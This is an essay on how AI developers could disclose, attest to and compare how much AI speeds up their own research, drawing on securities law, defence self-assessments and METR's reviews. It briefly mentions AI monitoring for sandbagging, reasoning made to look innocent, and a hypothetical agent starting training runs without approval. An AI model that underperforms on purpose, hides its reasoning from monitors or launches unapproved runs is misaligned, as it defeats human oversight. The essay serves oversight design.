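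Publishing only industry totals protects companies' figures less when there are few companies. Suppose three developers use 50, 42 and 8 units of computing power for internal inference, and the government publishes the total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 42 and learn that the other two use 58 between them. If it knows that the third is small, it can estimate that its main rival uses a little under 58, which is close to the true figure of 50. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one contributor could estimate another's figure this closely. Totals can also hide the most important changes. If one developer's figure doubles from 20 to 40 while another's falls from 40 to 20, the total stays the same.

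The main objection to publication is that it gives away trade secrets. Anthropic's version is stronger than the usual commercial one because it also concerns safety. Publishing a detailed account of what sped up its research would make the race more dangerous if it helped rivals go faster. Even a bare figure reveals something, since a rival that sees large gains may copy the investment without knowing the method.

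That argument applies best to details of method, such as which tasks the company automated and how it divided its computing power, and is much weaker for an overall estimate and its range. Anthropic has already published its code share, output per engineer and a staff estimate of a fourfold gain, so it evidently doesn't regard every productivity figure as dangerous. Secrecy also makes outside forecasts worse. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate. Legislators relying on such forecasts would have thought they had more time.

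Each developer could sensibly publish its central estimate, range and probability of being past a threshold, and send the supporting evidence confidentially to a regulator or an evaluator. Publishing some details after a delay could help, but the delay would have to be short, since the July models discussed in METR's review were already almost four months old when METR published it. Mowshowitz goes further and urges Congress to subpoena the full evidence. That would stop the company from controlling what officials see, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

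The public can use confidential evidence only if someone independent can say what it supports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting", so the terms of outside review matter. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can't know whether it has blocked a harsher one.

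METR's November assessment had better terms. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had removed it and whether the missing evidence mattered to METR's findings. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator could require the same for every confidential disclosure. A developer that withheld its forecasts would then at least have to tell the public that they exist and that the conclusion depends on them.

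## What signed attestations add

A regulator that can't see a developer's evidence can still ask someone at the company to sign the company's answer. A person who could lose money or a job over a number is more likely to ask where it came from, even though the signature itself adds no information about AI. The size of this effect depends on the attestation's wording, and officials have sometimes accepted wording that committed the signer to very little.

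### The parts of an attestation

Here is an invented attestation by a developer's chief research officer:

> I have reviewed the company's training logs and questioned the head of each research team. A person approved every training run that used more than $1 million of computing power from 1 April to 30 June. If I learn that this is wrong, the company will correct it within 30 days.

| Part | In this statement | A weaker version |
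|---|---|---|
| Signer | The officer who runs the research | "The company" |
| Assertion | A person approved every large run | The company "maintains appropriate oversight" |
| Standard of knowledge | None, so one unapproved run makes it false | "To my knowledge" |
| Inquiry | Reading the logs and questioning team heads | None stated |
| Duty to correct | Within 30 days | None |
| Penalty | Whatever the law behind the form provides | Embarrassment |

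Suppose an AI agent started three of the 40 large runs by itself and the officer never opened the logs. The assertion that a person approved every run would be false, and so would the claim to have reviewed the logs. "To my knowledge, a person approved every run" would be true, because the officer didn't know about the three. "After reasonable inquiry, I believe that a person approved every run" would not be honest, because the logs are the obvious place to look.

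Attesting only "to my knowledge" gives a signer a reason not to check, unless the law treats wilful ignorance as knowledge. The False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover three times its losses from people who make false claims for its money, does so. Under the Act, a person acts "knowingly" if they know a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. In a 2023 case against the supermarket chain SuperValu, the Supreme Court ruled that the test is what the defendant actually believed. A company that thought it was misreading a rule can't defend itself by showing later that a reasonable person might have read it the same way. The same approach would help with terms such as "human approval", which have several defensible readings.

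The law also separates facts from opinions. The number of runs an agent started is a fact, but an estimate of uplift is closer to an opinion because it compares the company with an imaginary one that has no AI. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company's statement to investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker may still be liable if they didn't hold the opinion, if it contains a false fact, or if they left out something about its basis that makes it misleading. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

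Suppose a company writes, "Based on our staff survey, we estimate that AI makes our research 1.8 times as fast." If there was no survey, the sentence makes a false statement of fact. If the survey pointed to 3 but a manager preferred 1.8, the sentence is misleading. If the company followed its survey and the true figure was 2.2, it made an honest mistake. An officer can reasonably attest that the company used the stated method and that they believe the result, but not that the result is right.

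### Officers of public companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. Each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on my knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading. They also state that the financial statements "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition.

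The rest of the certification concerns how information reaches the officers. They accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, say that they have evaluated them, and confirm that they have told the auditors about any significant weaknesses and any fraud by staff who help to run the controls. The knowledge qualifier protects an honest officer whose subordinates lied, but the statements about controls make it hard for an officer to claim that nobody told them about a problem.

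Section 906 adds criminal penalties. The same officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. Their certification is not limited to what they know, but the penalties depend on what they knew. An officer who certifies a report knowing it falls short faces up to a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

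No chief executive can check thousands of accounts, so many companies also use sub-certification, which the Act doesn't require. The manager who keeps a factory's books signs for the factory and lists any exceptions. The division head relies on those statements to sign for the division, and so on up to the chief executive. At an AI developer, a team lead who would e-mail a guess of "about 40%" might check the logs before signing for it. Sub-certification helps show which team made an error and which managers had doubts, but it doesn't make the total reliable. If 40 managers each have a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is only 0.95^40 ≈ 13%.

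In the best-known prosecution, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth became the first chief executive charged under the Act, in 2003. All five people who had served as the company's chief financial officer pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The result was discouraging because it showed how difficult it is to prove what someone at the top of a large company knew, even when the people below are willing to testify.

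Research on the law's wider effects is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act managers manipulated earnings less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also changed auditing and penalties, so these effects can't be attributed to the certifications alone. If an AI developer's officers had to certify that a person approved every run, the developer could adapt in a similar way by assigning someone to click "approve" on each one, which would make the certification true without giving people any more control than before.

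Section 302 covers everything in the report, so once a frontier developer is public, its officers also certify what it tells investors about its use of AI in its own research. But the company mostly decides how much to say, provided that it doesn't mislead investors about something material. The certification doesn't require it to disclose figures it chose to leave out.

### Contractors who score themselves

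American defence contractors sign attestations about how they protect sensitive government information on their own networks, which is closer to an AI developer's internal practices. The government's standard has 110 requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so the worst possible score is −203. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) has a field for the date by which the contractor will reach 110, so a company with a poor score can report it truthfully and say when it will improve.

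In 2020, the US Department of Defense published the scoring method and rated its confidence in contractors' scores as "Low" because they were self-generated. It reserved higher ratings for assessments by government staff. The government doesn't publish contractors' self-scores beside its own, so outsiders can't calculate the typical gap, but some known gaps are very large.

The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, its consultant told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the record in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case, and the whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000. The first score may have been a mistake, but the company left it on file for 11 months after its own consultant contradicted it. A duty to correct within 30 days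 would have made the delay a separate violation, with no need to prove what the company knew in 2021.

In another case, the Justice Department alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that processed no defence information. The university settled for $875,000 in 2025 without admitting liability. A later rule (Federal Register, 2025) gives each assessment a ten-character identifier and links it to each of the contractor's information systems. An attestation about AI-written code would likewise need to name the repositories it covers.

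Surveys suggest that contractors are too confident. In the days after 13 July 2026, the security company Kiteworks surveyed 273 of them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that 96% were confident their score would withstand review, but only 60% had a current score on file, so at least 36% were confident without one. In a separate industry study, MeriTalk reports that only 63% of contractors who had gone through an outside assessment passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had hired help to prepare. Kiteworks sells compliance products, and both studies rely on what contractors said about themselves, so these figures are only rough guides.

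The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was meant to replace many self-assessments with certification by approved outside firms. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites an official estimate that about 76,000 businesses would need an outside assessment, costing roughly $105,000 to $118,000 each. The Pentagon suspended the requirement on 13 July 2026, four months before it was to take effect. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), there were too few assessors, and officials feared that the cost would drive companies out of defence work. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to recruit more suppliers.

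Self-assessment is therefore the main check again. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, still requires contractors that hold the more sensitive information to assess themselves every three years. A senior official must affirm every year that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of" the requirements, or the contractor's status lapses. Government staff will assess selected companies. By September, the department had received more than 1,100 comments on reform, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

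The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the outside assessors, told the Pentagon that self-attestation had already failed, even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent. It has an interest in outside assessment, but it also admitted that its assessments of its own network had "lacked the necessary rigor", which it found after government staff assessed the network. It blamed a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a fault to their managers may be reporting their own poor performance. A team lead at an AI developer who had to report unlogged training runs would have the same conflict of interest.

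An AI regulator would at least avoid the shortage of assessors seen in defence contracting, because there are perhaps ten frontier developers. The Cyber AB counts just over 110 assessment firms and about 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025. At the average pace so far, certifying 76,000 businesses would take about 60 years, though the pace was rising. Detection would also be easier for an AI regulator. Even if prosecutors brought ten cases a year against defence contractors, each of the 76,000 businesses would have about a one in 7,600 chance of facing one, whereas a regulator with ten companies could examine each of them every year.

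Lawyers who advise contractors argue that the pause has made signing riskier. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that an outside assessment would have given a company a documented record of compliance. Without one, the company has to defend its own judgement. Jenner & Block also warns, in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, that inaccurate self-attestations remain grounds for a False Claims Act case. An AI developer might have the same reason to welcome an outside check on figures that its officers have to sign.

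### The software form

The US government also asked software companies to attest to how they write code. A May 2021 executive order led to a rule that federal agencies should collect attestations before using a company's software, and officials released a standard form in March 2024. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to the producer of the finished product. If the producer couldn't attest, an agency that wanted to keep using the product had to ask the White House budget office for an extension.

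The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that it made "consistent use" of listed practices, such as separating the computers on which it built software from the rest of its network. The signer also promised to notify agencies if any part of the attestation stopped being true. A wilfully false statement could be a federal crime. But some of the practices were loosely defined. The company had to make a "good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy, and to record where its components came from "to the greatest extent feasible". It would be very hard to prove that a company had lied about meeting those standards.

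The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the collection of attestations into procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), and then, on 23 January 2026, stopped requiring agencies to collect them. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the budget office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still ask for the attestation form.

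Steve Lipner, who heads SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the attestation wasn't especially burdensome. He writes that the group's main concern was that it covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework. He thinks almost any organisation with a mature security programme would meet the framework and have the documents to prove it. If so, the form took these companies little effort and gave the government little new information about them. Its value would have come from the companies that couldn't sign, but the government withdrew the requirement less than two years after releasing the form, which left little time to learn how many such companies there were or whether they improved.

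### Does signing make people more honest?

All three regimes rely on legal consequences. Psychologists have separately proposed that signing makes people more honest by reminding them of their morals. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheated less when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. Governments around the world tried to apply the result, since moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

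The result did not replicate. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people in total, compared with 161 in the two original laboratory experiments. Participants solved puzzles or rolled dice and reported their own scores for money. One study repeated an original experiment, this time with 1,235 people, who signed that their tax form was correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the six studies. All five of the original researchers co-wrote the paper.

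Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the original field experiment, in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Before the experiment began, one group's cars averaged about 75,000 miles and the other's about 60,000, a gap far too large to arise by chance between random groups of that size. In 2021, Data Colada, a blog where behavioural scientists check published research, presented evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to *Living #100* (Mazar, 2023), a note by one of the original authors.

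The failed replications concern where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about signing compared with not signing. Experiments with honesty oaths come closer to that question, and their results are modestly positive. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online game about paying tax. Ten raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. Experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best.

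*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a smaller effect in another set of experiments. If 30% of people would cheat without an oath, the result implies that about 25% would cheat with one. In one of the paper's studies, the oath seemed to increase dishonesty. Earlier research had found little sign that oaths work outside the laboratory.

These participants were alone, knew the truth and stood to gain a few dollars. An AI company's officer signs for figures that other people compiled and may have billions of dollars at stake. An oath can't correct a wrong number that the officer sincerely believes. Liability might, because it gives the officer a reason to have someone look for the error before signing. The most plausible benefit of a signature therefore comes before anyone signs, when lawyers question managers and managers recheck their figures, and it doesn't depend on where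 the signature line is on the page.

### METR's checklist for GPT-5

Specific assertions can be useful even without a law behind them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. Such a review is good evidence only if certain facts hold, some of which only OpenAI could know. For example, if a developer has trained a model to make its written reasoning look innocent, finding no signs of underperformance in that reasoning is much weaker evidence.

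METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of specific assertions on which METR's conclusions depended. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5's abilities and its monitoring results weren't misleading. To choose the assertions, METR worked out what would have to be true for its conclusion to hold, and asked only about the parts it couldn't observe. A regulator could choose its questions about a company's AI-written code in the same way.

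METR (2026) continued this approach in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it received updated answers to the "key claims" in a questionnaire from an earlier pilot. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, but warned readers not to treat the review as "robust formal oversight".

That earlier pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. A company with an awkward answer could therefore have left without readers knowing that METR had asked. A formal attestation regime should prevent this by publishing the name of each company that declines to sign, along with the statement it declined.

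### Careful lawyers and distant officers

Companies that face penalties for a false answer will have their lawyers write the answer, and lawyers prefer sentences that nobody can prove false. The early wording of Anthropic's securities filing, that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold, is a mild example. So a regulator could easily learn less from a signed statement than from an engineer's unsigned guess.

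The best reply is for the regulator to write the attestation and leave the company only a number or a yes or no to fill in, with space for exceptions. The defence scores support this. Because 104 and −142 are answers to the same precise question, investigators could show that MORSECORP's score was badly wrong. If the company had been asked only to affirm that it took cybersecurity seriously, investigators would have had nothing to compare.

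A company can answer even a precise question truthfully and still mislead. In the 1960s, a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, but didn't mention his own account in Geneva. In 1973, the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and said it was the questioner's job to press for a direct one. Companies also tend to take more care over what they must sign than over what they needn't, which is why the gaps that bothered Lipner in the software form matter.

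Section 302's clause about omissions offers a partial remedy. A developer's officer could attest that each number is correct and that the company has left out nothing that would make the numbers misleading as a set. The clause is vaguer than a number and harder to enforce, so it works best as an addition to the numbers.

Estimates need different treatment, because an officer who could go to prison for a wrong guess about uplift will refuse to guess. Lawmakers usually solve this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Since 1995, US securities law has protected a public company's forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't extend to initial public offerings, so it doesn't cover the predictions about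 future models in Anthropic's S-1.

That safe harbour is too generous to copy because of the word "or", which some courts have read to protect a well-labelled forecast even if the speaker knew it was false. A safe harbour for AI R&D estimates should require the company to believe its estimate, keep the calculation, give a range and disclose any materially different estimate made inside the company. Suppose two developers both report an acceleration of 1.6, and the true figure is later found to be 2.2. The first had one estimate and published it with its range of 1.3 to 2.3. The second had estimates of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4 and published only the lowest. The safe harbour should protect only the first developer. Some AI laws already exempt good-faith statements from their bans on false ones, but good faith is much easier to judge when the company has had to keep its calculations.

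Officers also sign statements they can't check. A chief executive can't verify 40,000 code changes any more than they could audit every hospital's accounts, and the HealthSouth verdict suggests that a jury may accept this as an excuse. Sub-certification gets signatures from people closer to the facts, but those people fear blame for what they report. They need a way to admit a problem that leaves them better off than hiding it would. The defence form provides one by including a date for reaching full marks. An AI form could let a team lead write that 12 runs have no record of approval and that logging will start on 1 September, and the regulator could treat that as a complete answer.

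### What an AI company's officers could sign

Most of the figures that developers publish about AI in their research mix something an officer can verify with something nobody can.

| Figure | An officer can sign that | An officer can't reasonably sign that |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, by who approved them | The counts match the logs, apart from the listed exceptions | People exercised good judgement in approving them |
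| Share of merged code written by AI | The numerator and denominator are correct and cover the named repositories | AI did that share of the research |
| Uplift from a staff survey | The company has published the questions, the number of people invited and all the answers, including those from before any follow-up | The median answer is the true uplift |
| Progress acceleration | This is the company's honest estimate, with its range and method | The true figure is below the threshold |
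| Expected acceleration | Management uses the same forecast in its own planning | The forecast will come true |

Different people should sign for different rows. The head of infrastructure can sign for the logs, and whoever ran the survey can sign for its results. The chief executive should sign for the estimates and the process that produced them, because only someone at that level can say what the board has seen. Signers should attest to counts without qualification, apart from any exceptions they list. For estimates, the wording should be "after reasonable inquiry, I believe," and the form should specify what that inquiry must include.

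Criminal penalties make sense for false counts and deliberate lies about method. When an estimate turns out to be wrong, a duty to correct it is more useful than a punishment. Quarterly certification may also be too infrequent. If a developer's models improve twice as fast as they used to, a figure from early July can be out of date by September. The officer should therefore promise to report any material change within a month.

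The most useful sentence in a signed attestation might be that the company has given no materially different estimate to its board, its investors or an outside evaluator. Few companies sign such a statement today. In August 2026, Anthropic's officers could have signed a statement that the company's progress had not yet doubled, but to attest that the public report gave the same picture as the private one, they would probably have had to add the words "just under".

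## Comparing and checking the answers

Two developers can each sign an accurate answer that readers can't compare with the other's. Suppose that North and South, two invented developers, both report that AI leads 60% of their research tasks. The figures match only by coincidence, because the developers measured different things. North divided its research into 20 broad tasks and left out contractors, while South listed 200 narrow tasks and counted everyone. North's answer covers April to June, and South's covers the whole year. North says AI "leads" a task when a person only approves the result, while South uses the word whenever AI does more than half the work.

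The two developers' answers can be compared only if both use the same list of tasks, denominator, dates and interpretation of the scale. A regulator can set the dates and the denominator in a sentence each. The list and the scale are harder to set because there is no agreement on what AI research consists of or how much AI must contribute to count as leading the work.

### A common list of tasks

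Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, an American database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 occupations. Its closest occupation to frontier AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that occupation's 15 tasks is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI company does.

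Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much finer list, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, has three parts: watching training runs and fixing problems as they appear, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. The list splits a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also divides tasks more finely when they require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that taste.

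They then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | A real speed-up, but a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large pieces of the work, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the work from a general request, with a person supervising and approving |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

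A developer could use the list to survey staff about uplift on each task, or to sort its logs of AI use into categories that other developers also use. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. The scale also combines how much AI does with how closely people supervise it, which is a weakness for disclosure. A company could move from 4 to 5 by removing an approval step, even if its models had not improved, so a form should ask about approval separately.

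Someone also has to decide how much each task counts towards a total. Weighting tasks by the hours staff spend on them can understate how much work AI does. Suppose a team spends 60 hours a week writing code and 40 deciding what to build. AI then takes over the coding, leaving people only five hours of it a week. The share of staff hours spent on AI-led tasks is now 5/45 = 11%, although AI does work that used to take 60% of the team's time.

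Fixing the weights at their level in an agreed earlier period would give 60%. Using the same weights for every company also keeps differences in staffing from looking like differences in AI use. But fixed weights go out of date, since some tasks may disappear. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their results if they can communicate in other ways. Developers should therefore publish the rating for each task alongside any total.

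### Putting two companies on one scale

Even with the same list, one company may answer 3 where another would answer 4. Survey researchers address this problem with anchoring vignettes. Every respondent rates the same fictional cases, and the analyst uses those ratings to interpret what respondents say about themselves.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexican ones. But more than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a fictional person in a vignette who could not vote and suffered in silence. Once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

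For AI research, the method has four steps:

1. The regulator chooses a task, such as monitoring training runs, and describes several fictional laboratories, from the least automated to the most.
2. Every respondent rates each fictional laboratory from 0 to 5.
3. The respondent rates their own laboratory on the same scale. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, recommend asking this after the vignettes, so that everyone has the same examples in mind.
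4. The analyst discards the numbers and keeps only where the respondent's own laboratory falls among the fictional ones.

Suppose there are three fictional laboratories. At Ash, software alerts an engineer to a failing run, and the engineer finds the cause and fixes it. At Birch, an AI agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. At Cedar, the agent fixes most failures overnight and tells the engineers in the morning. Respondents at North and South give these ratings:

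| Laboratory | Rating by North | Rating by South |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2 | 1 |
| Birch | 4 | 2 |
| Cedar | 5 | 4 |
| Their own | 4 | 3 |

Three vignettes create seven possible positions: below Ash (1), level with Ash (2), between Ash and Birch (3), level with Birch (4), between Birch and Cedar (5), level with Cedar (6) and above Cedar (7). North rates itself level with Birch, so its position is 4. South rates itself between Birch and Cedar, so its position is 5. South is therefore more automated than North, although its own rating was lower than North's.

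Ties make the result less precise. If South had given Birch, Cedar and itself a 3, its position could be anywhere from 4 to 6, and the analyst couldn't tell whether South was ahead of North or level with it.

The method assumes that people judge their own laboratory by the same standard they apply to the fictional ones. Suppose North's respondent believes North is a 5 but reports a 4 to keep the company below a regulator's threshold. An honest 5 would have placed North level with Cedar, at position 6, and shown that it is more automated than South. The unadjusted ratings put North and South in the right order, and the adjustment reversed it. A respondent who understands the method could also make their own company look less automated by rating the fictional laboratories higher.

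It also assumes all respondents picture the same laboratory. "Most failures" might mean crashed machines to one engineer and subtle faults in the training data to another. A more exact description helps, such as "the agent fixed 38 of 40 failures, including two caused by bad data". The vignettes must also differ in only one respect. If one fictional agent proposes clever fixes but needs approval, while another acts alone but only restarts machines, respondents may reasonably disagree about which laboratory is more automated.

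In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions among older people in England and rejected them for ratings of physical and mental functioning, although a weaker test of the first assumption found less evidence against it for mental functioning. Vignettes are therefore best suited to staff surveys, where each person has little to gain from a particular answer. A company should report counts of anything it can count, such as unapproved training runs.

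### Two disclosure exercises

Two existing exercises ask AI companies broader questions, and their results show how much the format affects whether answers can be compared. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on conduct for developers of advanced AI. The form covers seven subjects, including how organisations identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Most questions, such as how the organisation defines or classifies different types of risk, invite free-text answers.

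Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Japanese telecommunications companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD published their answers without auditing them. Readers could see which practices an organisation chose to describe, but if it left one out, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the practice or just hadn't thought to mention it. They also couldn't compare the number of serious risks that two organisations had found, because each used its own definition of risk.

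The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, takes nearly the opposite approach. It awards one point for each of 100 items that a developer discloses in enough detail, such as the computing power it used in training. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some companies prepared reports for the researchers, who gathered public information about the rest.

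The index applies the same criteria to every company, so its scores are much easier to compare than the OECD's free text. But it measures whether a company discloses something, not what the company does. Two developers could both earn the point for disclosing training computation even if they counted it differently. Two companies could also score 50 points each without disclosing any of the same items.

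Comparisons between years are weaker still. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new items on data acquisition, use and monitoring, and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because Meta and Mistral, which the researchers had scored before, also dropped sharply. To find out how much companies' openness had changed, a reader would have to compare only the companies and items in both editions.

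### Changing a question without losing the trend

Regulators will also need to revise their questions as AI changes. The safest way is to ask the old and new versions together for a while. Suppose a regulator decides to exclude tests and configuration files when measuring the share of merged code written by AI. A developer that reported 80% under the old rule in the first quarter would report both figures for the second quarter, 84% under the old rule and 70% under the new one. For the third quarter, it would report only the new figure, 75%.

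The overlap lets readers multiply the earliest figure by 70/84 to estimate that it would have been about 67% under the new rule, which gives a trend of 67%, 70% and 75%. Without the overlap, they would see a fall from 84% to 75%. This conversion assumes that the relationship between the versions stays the same, so an overlap of several quarters is better than one. Each company also needs its own conversion, because companies write different amounts of routine code.

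Running the old and new versions of a survey at the same time can mislead if they go to different people. Before the US government redesigned its main employment survey in January 1994, it tried the new version for 18 months on a separate sample of about 12,000 households. Unemployment in that sample came out about half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. After the switch, officials gave the old version to the separate sample. Polivka and Miller (1995), in *The CPS After the Redesign*, concluded that the new method had little effect on the overall rate, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the separate sample.

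In a large survey, staff can be randomly assigned to answer the old or new version of a question. If 60% of 200 people say yes to the old version and 50% of another 200 say yes to the new one, the wording probably accounts for the difference. But the margin of error on that 10-point difference is also about 10 points, so the survey can't measure the size of the effect precisely. Ten companies are too few to split this way, so each should answer both versions, with half answering the old one first in case the order matters.

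Overlap cannot help if the available respondents change too. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when METR repeated its productivity trial. Subtracting the first trial's result from the second's would therefore mix a change in AI's effect with a change in the people and tasks.

When a published figure changes, the developer should keep the old one available, date the revision and say whether new data or a new method caused the change. For example, Mowshowitz reports that the figure for Anthropic's progress acceleration rose from about 1.7× to 1.9×. Without an explanation, a reader could conclude that the company had sped up between the two publications and miss that METR had added internal models.

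### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far of a developer's claims about AI use in its own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

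METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa writes that one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't test them itself. It made its judgement independently, but most of the data it used came from Anthropic.

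The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Progress acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8× |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
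| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1× to 2.9×, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

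Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. A company comparing its acceleration with Anthropic's would have to settle these questions first. If one developer reported 1.9× from its own models and another reported 1.4× from all developers' models, the difference might be due entirely to method.

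METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. The 80% is an informed opinion, and the total acceleration is also uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be an acceleration of 1.08× at the bottom of METR's range and about 2.5× at the top.

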